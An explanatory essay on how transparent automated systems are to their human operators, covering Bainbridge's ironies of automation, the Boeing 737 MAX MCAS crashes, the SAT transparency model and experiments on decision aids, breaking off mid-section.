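# Transparency of Automated Systems to Their Human Operators, and Its Limits as Speed and Complexity Grow

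## What does it mean for automation to be transparent to its operator?

Human factors researchers use "transparency" to mean how far the operator of an automated system can see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Their field studies how people work with machines and tries to fit the machines to the people. The operator is whoever supervises the system in use and may have to correct it or take over, such as a pilot with the autopilot on, a technician in the control room of a chemical works, or a driver whose car steers itself. Researchers care about transparency largely because of accidents. *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (Endsley, 2019), testimony to the US House of Representatives, cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The testimony also cites a separate review that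 put poor understanding of automation and poor transparency of its behaviour among the biggest problems behind such accidents.

A driver steering by hand watches the road, feels the forces in the wheel, and uses both to correct the steering continually. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, point out that with automatic lane keeping the driver can still see the road but may no longer feel those forces. The driver's job also changes to choosing the speed and route, watching, and stepping in if the car drifts. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches, and intervenes while a machine carries out the task.

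To do it well, the driver needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening (the lane markings are faint here), understanding it (the camera may lose them) and projecting what will happen next (the car may wander at the bend). Making that prediction takes a mental model, a person's working idea of how the system behaves. A driver who doesn't know that the car steers by camera has no reason to worry about faint markings. The driver also needs spare mental capacity. Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to the person's capacity, and in a self-steering car it can stay near zero for an hour and then jump within a second when the car drifts towards a lorry. A driver is "out of the loop" if they have by then lost awareness or steering skill because the car was steering itself.

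### Why supervising is hard

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that supervising an automated system is in important ways harder than doing the work oneself. Designers automate, Bainbridge wrote, because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of duties, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

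Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new level with a few actions and have the output settle smoothly, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again, and usually has to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also loses track of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called to an automated plant by an alarm doesn't have that time.

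Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

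A company installs a computer to make certain decisions because it can make them faster than a person can, and take more variables into account. For the same reason, no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge observed that if designers want operators to follow the decisions in detail, they have to make the computer decide by methods and at a rate that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

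Bainbridge based her points on a modest number of studies and on the process plants of the day. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, revisited them forty years later and judged that they still held in aviation, process control, drilling and road transport, among other fields.

Much of the later evidence comes from aircraft. A modern flight-control computer has many modes, and how it responds to an instruction depends on which mode it is in. A mode error is acting as though the machine were in one mode when it is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) combines simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with crews. Pilots describing incidents kept asking what the machine was doing, what it would do next, and how they had got into that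 mode.

Woods and Sarter call the resulting events automation surprises. They begin when a pilot makes a mode error, or when the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic or the conditions its sensors detect, leaving the crew with a wrong picture of the aircraft. The displays hold data that would correct this picture, but crews generally notice the mistake only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may not have much time to recover. According to Woods and Sarter, the danger is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. They add that most of these breakdowns have no serious consequences, because crews are good at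 compensating and a crash requires several other things to go wrong as well.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum". As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over when they must. Adding automation can mean automating more functions, using automation for longer periods, giving it higher levels of control or having it perform longer sequences of tasks. Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance and reduced engagement, since people who watch a task understand it less well than people who perform it. Designers can improve displays, but Endsley says the loss of engagement is hard to overcome even when the design is good and the operator is vigilant. If so, transparency alone cannot fully solve the problem.

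People are also poor judges of whether they have dropped out of the loop. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley describes, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported increased complacency and 15 per cent reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. These reports may be partly consistent, since a driver with free attention can look around more at one moment and drift off at the next. But a meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were on objective measures, so an operator's own sense of awareness is weak evidence of actual awareness.

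The conundrum summarises research but doesn't measure how strong the effect is. The closest measurement comes from an analysis that pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the work or reached a later stage. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, to relate the degree of automation to each outcome. While the automation worked, performance rose with its degree (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34, from nine). With more automation, situation awareness also fell (−0.29, from eleven) and people reported a slightly lower workload (−0.24, from twelve). Endsley credits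 Chris Wickens with naming this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Performance after a breakdown fell most steeply between automation that only analysed information and automation that also chose the action. In experiments comparing the two, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure rests on six experiments at most. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers had to work from rankings of which differences reached statistical significance, and in all but four experiments the participants were students. The result for awareness is less certain than its average suggests, because five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The researchers looked for signs that clearer displays reduced the fall in performance and found none, though they thought they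 had too little data to rule it out. The pooled results are fairly good evidence that people who rely on more automation cope worse when it fails, but they leave open whether showing people more would help.

### Seeing into the automation, or seeing through it

Showing operators more information remains the obvious thing to try. Endsley reports that some engineers assume pilots need less information once automation is flying the aircraft, but argues that pilots need more. The pilot still has to follow the aircraft, and now also has to follow the automation and needs some way to check whether it is reliable.

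Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US nuclear industry, call this "seeing-into" transparency. Under their definition, the operator should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. The definition doesn't specify whether the operator gets this information from a display while the system works or from an explanation before or afterwards. Researchers disagree about what belongs on the list. The best-known scheme, the SAT model, sorts the information into three levels.

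In other branches of engineering, the word means nearly the opposite. Specialists in remote-controlled machinery call a robot arm transparent when the operator forgets it is there and seems to be handling the object directly. Designers of computer networks and mobile communications use the word in the same way. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency. Two teams could therefore agree that a system should be transparent and then build opposite things, one exposing the mechanism and the other hiding it. Skraaning and Jamieson had earlier proposed the word "apparency" for the human factors sense, borrowing it from a 1978 work by Sheridan and Verplank, but the 2020 report mostly uses "seeing-into transparency".

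### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two senses differ in substance, as Skraaning and colleagues argue using the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Designing a new airframe is extremely expensive, so the company modified the existing 737, whose body dated from the 1960s. The new fuel-efficient engines were too large to fit under the wing in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled, making pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

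Boeing added software to the 737 MAX called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated when the pilots were flying by hand. If a sensor indicated that the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the 737s that pilots already knew, so that airlines would not have to pay for much new training.

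Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The flight crew manual did not mention it, the training for pilots moving to the MAX left it out, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was acting. MCAS also broke a habit that pilots had good reason to trust from earlier 737s, where pulling back on the control column interrupted an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Endsley explains that pulling back did not stop MCAS on the MAX. Switching off the autopilot did not stop it either.

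The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took its input from only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS would repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally. The version Boeing had built for a US Air Force tanker compared two sensors and engaged only once.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how two of the aircraft crashed. In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. On its next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but did not report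 using the switches. The following day a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while they struggled against it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

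Endsley analyses the Lion Air crash in terms of situation awareness. The pilots had no mental model of MCAS with which to interpret what the aircraft was doing, and no display that could have given them one. The faulty sensor did set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but these sent the crew to the wrong checklists and added to their workload while they were pulling hard on the controls. Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond to such a failure within about three seconds. Endsley contrasts this assumption with a NASA study in which pilots responded correctly to 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies but only 7 per cent of emergencies for which they had no training.

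Boeing kept MCAS out of pilots' view partly because its engineers thought of it as a fail-safe function that would run in the background. They had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, and later folded it into an existing indicator for another system, the speed trim. But documents from the congressional inquiry, cited by Skraaning and colleagues, suggest that money was also a motive. According to the minutes of one Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing asked by email to remove MCAS from the crew manual and the training material, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved. Skraaning and colleagues mention a more sympathetic motive, a wish to spare pilots another indicator for a system they would never have to touch, but concede that the record does little to support it. Republicans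 on the House committee called the majority's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but that objection applies less to the minutes and emails than to the committee's conclusions.

Skraaning and colleagues interpret all this as Boeing choosing seeing-through transparency when pilots needed the other kind. That seems to describe the result correctly, but it may be too generous about Boeing's reasoning, given how much of the correspondence concerned certification. The deeper fault was that Boeing hid MCAS from pilots while counting on them to supervise it. Its safety analysis assumed that if MCAS misfired, the crew would recognise the problem and counter it without further training.

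It is harder to say how much a display would have changed. The crew that flew the day before the Lion Air crash stopped the nose-down movements without one, thanks to a third pilot who was not flying the aircraft. A second sensor might have prevented both crashes even if the pilots had known no more than they did. Skraaning and colleagues themselves wonder whether a hidden MCAS could have been safe with several sensors, better sensor maintenance and a less overloaded cockpit.

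### When hidden automation works

Their doubt is reasonable, because plenty of automation is useful without being visible to its operator. Electronic stability control in cars detects a loss of traction during braking or steering and compensates for it without telling the driver anything useful beforehand. Skraaning and colleagues say it saves thousands of lives worldwide every year, and they see little technical reason to make its workings visible. A driver in a skid has no time to read about them and could do nothing helpful with the information.

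With stability control, the driver only has to keep steering. The contrast with MCAS suggests that designers can hide a function's inner workings if it is reliable enough that nobody has to step in, or if stepping in would be useless. Showing those workings would then mostly add clutter. Skraaning and colleagues ask, as an open research question, whether designers could use some general features of a problem to choose which kind of transparency to provide. They warn that showing operators everything about an advanced system would almost certainly overload them.

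Hidden automation can also fail to help even when it works as designed. Antilock brakes adjust brake pressure to prevent skidding, which should make driving safer, but Lee and Seppelt report that the brakes have not brought the expected benefit. This is partly because drivers adapt their behaviour to what the brakes can do.

### Available, understood and usable in time

When the operator has to step in, "the operator could see what the system was doing" can mean several things, and people who argue about transparency often switch between these meanings. The weakest claim is that the information was available. On Lion Air flight 610 it was not, since neither the cockpit nor the manual contained anything about MCAS, so the pilots could not have found it by paying closer attention.

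A stronger claim is that the operator understood the information. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, another case that Lee and Seppelt describe, lost its satellite positioning signal, and its navigation system switched to estimating position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours, the electronic chart showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted miles away. The chart did not indicate the quality of its data, but the crew could see other evidence of the error, including nearby boats, lights on the shore, and a change in the colour of the water where it grew shallow. They still trusted the chart until the ship ran aground.

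The strongest claim is that the operator could use the information in time. By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive on how to respond, and the crew of flight 302 followed its instruction to cut power to the stabiliser. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not easily move the stabiliser by hand, possibly because they had lost track of their speed while relying on the automatic throttle. Endsley's account of what they knew about their speed is tentative because it relies on a preliminary accident report. The crew held the nose up by force for about two and a half minutes. Then they switched the power back on, presumably because they could hold it no longer, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

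Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they leave the operator to respond. If a process can keep running for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong, a person can handle the shutdown. If it fails within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge thought that if engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between those cases, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. An experiment in which operators study a display and then answer questions about it can test whether they understood it, but not whether they would have acted soon enough.

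## What must an operator be shown, and is the idea well defined?

No display can usefully show an operator everything, so designers have to choose what to include. Human factors researchers have produced several schemes to help them, and an example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a coastguard officer is organising a search for a missing kayaker shortly before sunset. The officer uses a decision aid, a system that recommends an action for a person to accept or reject. The aid recommends sending a drone, which would reach the search area in eleven minutes, although a boat could get there in six.

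### Trust, and what it should rest on

The coastguard officer should trust the aid about as much as it deserves, accepting its recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust. Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust in automation develops from its purpose, process and performance. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) explain purpose as how far people are using the system as its designer intended, process as whether its algorithm suits the task, and performance as its reliability, predictability and capability. The officer would want to know that the aid was built for searches at sea, that its way of comparing vehicles makes sense in failing light, and how often its past recommendations worked out. Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history,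 simply enough not to overwhelm the operator.

Showing operators more about a system need not make them trust it more. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, thought researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, mostly as explanations of odd behaviour or reliability figures. Lyons listed four kinds of information about a robot and called each a model. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the principles it acts on, including whether it might ever override an order. The task model covers what it is doing now, its progress, and what it can and cannot do in present conditions. The analytical model covers how it reaches its decisions, and the environment model covers its information about the terrain, the weather, any threats and the time available.

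Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone. If the robot was supposed to be flying back to base, the same hovering would suggest a fault.

Lyons also wanted the robot to report what it has registered about the people it works with, including who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems overloaded or tired. But Lyons did not expect all of this to appear on a screen, and warned that too much information could confuse and frustrate people. In training, before they use the robot, operators can learn its purpose and how it analyses data.

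### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, drew on Lee and See's work and on Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and projecting. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels that match Endsley's. Level 1 shows the operator the system's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 shows the system's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 shows the predicted consequences, the chance of success, and any uncertainty in those predictions.

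For the missing kayaker, the aid's display might read as follows.

| SAT level | Text on the officer's display |
|---|---|
| Level 1: what the aid proposes | Send Drone 2 to search the north bay. Drone 2 is on its pad with a full battery. Route: around the airfield. |
| Level 2: why | The boat is nearer (6 minutes against 11), but it has only a daylight camera and the sun sets in 20 minutes. Drone 2 has a thermal camera. The route avoids the airfield's no-fly zone. |
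| Level 3: what it expects | Drone 2 will arrive in 11 minutes, finish searching 40 minutes later and land with 20 per cent of its battery left. If the kayaker is in the bay, the chance of a find is 80 per cent. |
| Level 3 with uncertainty added | The wind report is three hours old, so the battery on landing could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent. Fog may form, and its effect on the thermal camera is uncertain. The plan assumes that the kayak has not drifted out of the bay. |

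With level 1 alone, the officer can check that the aid is working on the right search, but may well overrule it because the boat is nearer. Level 2 gives the aid's reasons for its recommendation despite the boat being nearer, and the officer can check them. If the boat's crew fitted a thermal camera last week, the officer can tell that the recommendation rests on an outdated fact. Level 3 lets the officer judge whether the plan is good enough, and the uncertainty line shows that the officer should first find out the current wind.

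Chen and colleagues do not think every display needs all of this. They describe their levels as "simply different aspects" of transparency, whereas in Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one before. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3).

Chen and colleagues found no settled way to display uncertainty. People misread extreme probabilities, and the scale affects how they read them. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges instead of single probabilities, as in the battery example, and using graphics where possible.

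The officer can only read the display above. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended the model so that information flows both ways. The officer might know that the airfield has closed for the night, tell the aid to ignore the no-fly zone, and get back a shorter route. Without the level 2 text, the officer would not have known that the no-fly zone was affecting the plan. The system also shows how it represents the operator's task and the work they share, much as Lyons had proposed.

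The extension is sensible, but it stretches the meaning of "transparency". An operator who can change the plan has some control over the system as well as a view of it. Skraaning and colleagues note that a designer can provide the view without the control.

### Starting from the decision

A scheme for ships orders the information differently. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) designed displays for a person supervising a ship that steers itself clear of other vessels. They divided the system's work into four stages: detecting objects, analysing the risk, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. They decided that a supervisor would probably need to know, at a minimum, whether the ship could avoid the collision at all, so the displays begin with the choice of manoeuvre and work backwards.

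The minimum display is a radar picture with the ship's planned track drawn over it for the next three six-minute steps. In one example, a supervisor can see that the plan is to give way and that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. The next layer adds the analysis behind the plan. It marks the vessel on a collision course in red and another vessel that matters to the manoeuvre in orange, and shows where the ship has room to turn. The last layer labels every detected object and shows the state of the system's sensors. The fourth stage, carrying out the manoeuvre, has no layer because it involves no further information processing.

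Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a display, built on the SAT model, for a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. It includes the robot's perception of its surroundings in level 1, the most basic level, whereas the ship's display puts detected objects last. Each order may suit its own user, but the two schemes differ on which information is basic.

### Why "more transparency" is not one quantity

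Skraaning and colleagues regard SAT as the most ambitious scheme of its kind but conclude that nobody has yet validated it. They criticise its conceptual foundations as weak and its content and structure as ambiguous. Endsley numbered the levels of awareness because each depends on the one before it; a person cannot understand what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues kept the numbers but dropped this dependence, so it is unclear why there should be three levels, or why they should be levels at all. One kind of information can also support more than one kind of awareness. For example, an officer who knows why the aid avoids the airfield can also predict its next route.

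Designers have also had trouble deciding which level a piece of information belongs to. The original SAT report lists the system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. On the supply robot's display, level 1 included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, and level 2 added the top "motivator" behind its actions. Both seem to explain why the robot acts as it does. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put the same content at different levels, or at several at once, within a single display. They also found inconsistencies between displays from the laboratory that devised the model.

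Uncertainty is particularly hard to assign to a level. Chen and colleagues put it in level 3, with the predictions. Some experimenters followed them, while others added it as a separate fourth step. Endsley and Jones, whose account appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), find uncertainty at every level. The data may be old or contradictory, the system may misclassify what it detects, its forecast may be wrong, and the chosen action may not have the desired result. In the kayaker example, the three-hour-old wind report is a problem with the data and the fog is a problem with the forecast, and a display could show either one without the other.

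This matters when researchers compare experiments. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five studies for the Australian defence department and sorted their displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency. Medium meant much the same in all five, since each team had added the system's reasoning. At the high level they diverged:

- One team added uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".
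- Three added predictions. In one of these studies the display stated that a particular drone should arrive first.
- One added the age of the report behind the recommendation, for example that it was an hour old. This gave operators more information, but the experimenters thought it had also created ambiguity.

The bottom of the scale is also poorly defined. In the study that used the age of reports, the simplest display showed only that the system recommended a change of route. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call this condition "no transparency", while Bhaskara classes it as low transparency. Under the SAT model's definition, it belongs in level 1 because it shows the operator what action the system proposes. Skraaning and colleagues say that a baseline control condition would have tested the model more thoroughly. Without one, an experiment can compare level 1 with fuller displays but cannot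 measure the effect of level 1 itself.

So displays cannot always be ranked by transparency. Suppose one version of the coastguard display has levels 1 and 2, so it gives reasons but no forecast, and another has levels 1 and 3, so it gives a forecast but no reasons. Neither contains everything in the other, so neither is more transparent in general. A display with all three levels contains more than either, but it also takes longer to read. Most of these experiments added each new level to the previous ones, which changes both the kind and the amount of information. If operators then do worse, the new information may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read.

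Two displays can contain the same information and lead to different decisions. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people take more risks when they read odds in terms of losses than when they read the same odds in terms of success. They therefore recommend that military displays give the chance of success. An 80 per cent chance of finding the kayaker and a 20 per cent chance of missing them are the same fact, so a scheme that only lists what a display contains would treat the two displays as equally transparent.

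Researchers disagree about whether transparency is a property of the interface or of the operator's awareness. Chen and colleagues define it as how well an interface enables an operator to comprehend the system's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of the system's behaviour, reliability and intention. If the display is excellent but the operator never looks at it, the system is transparent by Chen's definition but not by Bhaskara's.

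### What the schemes are good for

Defenders can reply that the schemes are tools for designers and do not have to be predictive theories. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues write that the SAT model is meant to organise the issues involved in keeping a person aware of what a system is doing, and to identify what information people need. Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly say that their four stages provide "at minimum, a means to organize the information". *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compares four such models as guides to what researchers should disclose about automation, and how and when they should disclose it.

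This is a fair defence of a checklist. If Boeing had checked MCAS against the three SAT levels, it would have found that MCAS gave pilots no information at any of them. The schemes also overlap more than the disputes suggest. The National Academies committee compared several of them and found general agreement that operators need to see a system's current state, goals, plans and progress.

But the SAT researchers also claim, in the 2018 paper, that one of their projects showed the model was effective in predicting performance. A model that predicts performance has to meet a higher standard than a checklist. Skraaning and colleagues don't accept that the schemes are ready for designers to use. They write that the technical basis for seeing-into transparency is "insufficient to inform design", and that designers have no known substitute for testing each display under realistic conditions. That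 seems right for nuclear control rooms, which are their concern, but it may be too strict as a general rule, because a designer who plans to test several displays still needs some way to decide what to put on them.

The other reply is that what to show depends on the task. Nobody seems to dispute this. Chen and colleagues allow for it when they drop level 2 under time pressure, and van de Merwe and colleagues say a supervisor's needs may change with the circumstances at sea. But it helps a designer only if someone can say which features of a task call for which information. The National Academies committee listed this among the questions that still need research, and suggested examining the type of task, context, time pressure and kind of user. Until researchers have some answers, almost any experimental result is compatible with the claim that what to show depends on the task.

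### How deeply should the operator understand?

In their classification of design approaches, Skraaning and colleagues use "apparency" for the seeing-into sense of transparency. Adopting the word would end the confusion with the seeing-through sense, but it would not tell a designer what to put on the coastguard officer's screen, and few of the researchers cited here have adopted it.

Skraaning and colleagues' classification also raises a question that the contents of a display cannot settle, which is how deeply the operator should understand the system. They distinguish three depths:

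- **Full comprehension** means that the operator understands in depth how the automation works. The coastguard officer would know how the aid weighs distance, daylight and battery life against each other, and could work out its recommendation in advance.
- **Attainable comprehension** means that the operator gets a simplified rationale for the decisions of a system that is otherwise opaque. The officer would read that the drone is the better choice because of its thermal camera, though the actual calculation might involve hundreds of factors.
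- **Minimal comprehension** is seeing-through transparency. The officer would report a missing kayaker and a suitable vehicle would set off.

Skraaning and colleagues added the middle category after reading about AI systems that even their developers struggle to understand. They compare it to a translucent box, between a glass box that an operator can see into and a black box. Because smarter systems have so far tended to be harder to understand, the researchers expect that operators may be unable to fully understand much of the future automation in nuclear plants. But they had found no method for designing a translucent system. One suggestion is to draw on relationships in which people work with a partner they only partly understand, such as a rider with a horse or a hunter with a dog.

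They say the simplified rationale is meant to help operators "justify and build trust" in the system's decisions. This aim differs from calibrated trust, which should fall when the system is unreliable. A short, plausible reason can make a bad recommendation easier to accept. For example, if the drone's thermal camera had been broken since the morning and the aid's records did not show it, the officer would still read that the drone was the better choice because of its camera.

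## Do transparent displays improve operators' decisions?

Researchers who give people recommendations that are sometimes wrong can test whether displaying reasons helps people catch the bad ones or mostly makes the bad ones more convincing.

In the usual experiment, a volunteer directs simulated vehicles while a decision aid recommends a plan for each mission, which the volunteer can accept or replace with an alternative. The researchers make some of the plans wrong on purpose and vary how much the display shows about the aid's reasoning. They then count how often the volunteer accepts a wrong plan, called overreliance, and how often the volunteer rejects a correct one, called disuse.

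*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the earliest experiments built on the SAT levels. Each participant managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through eight missions with each of three displays. For every mission, the aid offered a preferred plan and a second choice. The preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted.

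The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the aid's reasons, in text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked what the aid was uncertain about. Bhaskara gives the results for the second and third displays, and the National Academies committee quotes the gains from each display to the next, so the figures for the simplest display can be calculated by subtraction.

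| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the reasons helped participants both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Adding uncertainty information hardly changed how often they accepted right advice, but they rejected wrong advice much more often. Over eight missions, these rates work out to about 5.5 correct decisions with the plans alone, 6.4 with reasons and 6.9 with uncertainty added. Accepting every preferred plan would have produced five correct decisions. Participants did not take longer or report a higher workload with the fuller displays.

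The experiment may overstate the benefit of the displays, though. Bhaskara points out that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so participants could safely trust it. In a real system, the fault that makes a recommendation wrong may also make the supporting information wrong, as the coastguard's broken thermal camera would. The aid was also wrong three times in eight, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.

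### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Showing operators the reasons for a system's advice may lead them to accept more of it, but whether this improves their decisions depends on which advice they accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coastguard's aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that the officer tries three displays.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) |
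|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% (72 of 80) | 50% (10 of 20) | 82 | 82 | 1.28 |
| Helpful | 90% (72 of 80) | 30% (6 of 20) | 78 | 86 | 1.81 |
| Persuasive | 95% (76 of 80) | 65% (13 of 20) | 89 | 83 | 1.26 |

With the helpful display, the officer accepts the fewest recommendations and makes the most correct decisions. The officer accepts the most recommendations with the persuasive display.

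Overall accuracy can also be misleading. It is slightly higher with the persuasive display than with the plain one, even though the officer accepts 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Right recommendations are much more common, so four extra correct acceptances outweigh the three extra mistakes. An officer who accepted every recommendation without checking would be correct 80 times, or 95 times if the aid were 95 per cent reliable.

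Many researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how ready that person is to say yes. Imagine that the officer forms an impression of each recommendation and accepts it if the impression is good enough. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

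d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Ninety per cent of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 and half lies below the mean, so z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0. The plain display therefore gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The persuasive display gives 1.645 − 0.385 = 1.26, so the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad than with the plain display, even though accuracy is higher.

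A separate measure, c, describes the officer's readiness to agree. It equals minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a more negative value means a stronger bias towards accepting. For the plain display c is −0.64, for the helpful one −0.38 and for the persuasive one −1.02.

Applying the formula to Mercado's averages gives a d′ of about 0.8 with the plans alone, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty added. This is only a rough check, because researchers normally calculate d′ for each person and then average the results. But it suggests that participants judged the advice better, since a general readiness to agree would not have raised d′.

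### Experiments in Western Australia

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly tested transparency with a similar task. A participant chooses between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel consumption and how easy they are to discover. Each factor has a percentage weight, and conditions along the route, such as rain, change the scores. An aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and suggests one vehicle.

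In most of these experiments, the fuller display includes bar graphs of how the Recommender reached its scores. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey but the Recommender adds only 10. The map shows 14 and the graph shows 10, so a participant can catch the mistake by comparing them. With the simpler display, participants would have to work out the scores themselves.

The early results were discouraging. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave participants a calculator to check an automated aid's advice, but charged them money to use it. People with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display gives people the same assurance for less effort. But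 participants who skipped the calculator were relying on the aid's own account of its work instead of an independent calculation. When the stakes were higher, people checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a worse result from another 2021 experiment, by Bhaskara, Loft and others. Participants with more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and had lower sensitivity.

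Later experiments were more encouraging, at least when the advice was right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people. All saw the Recommender's final scores, and about half also saw how it had calculated them. The Recommender was 65 per cent reliable for some participants and 90 per cent reliable for others.

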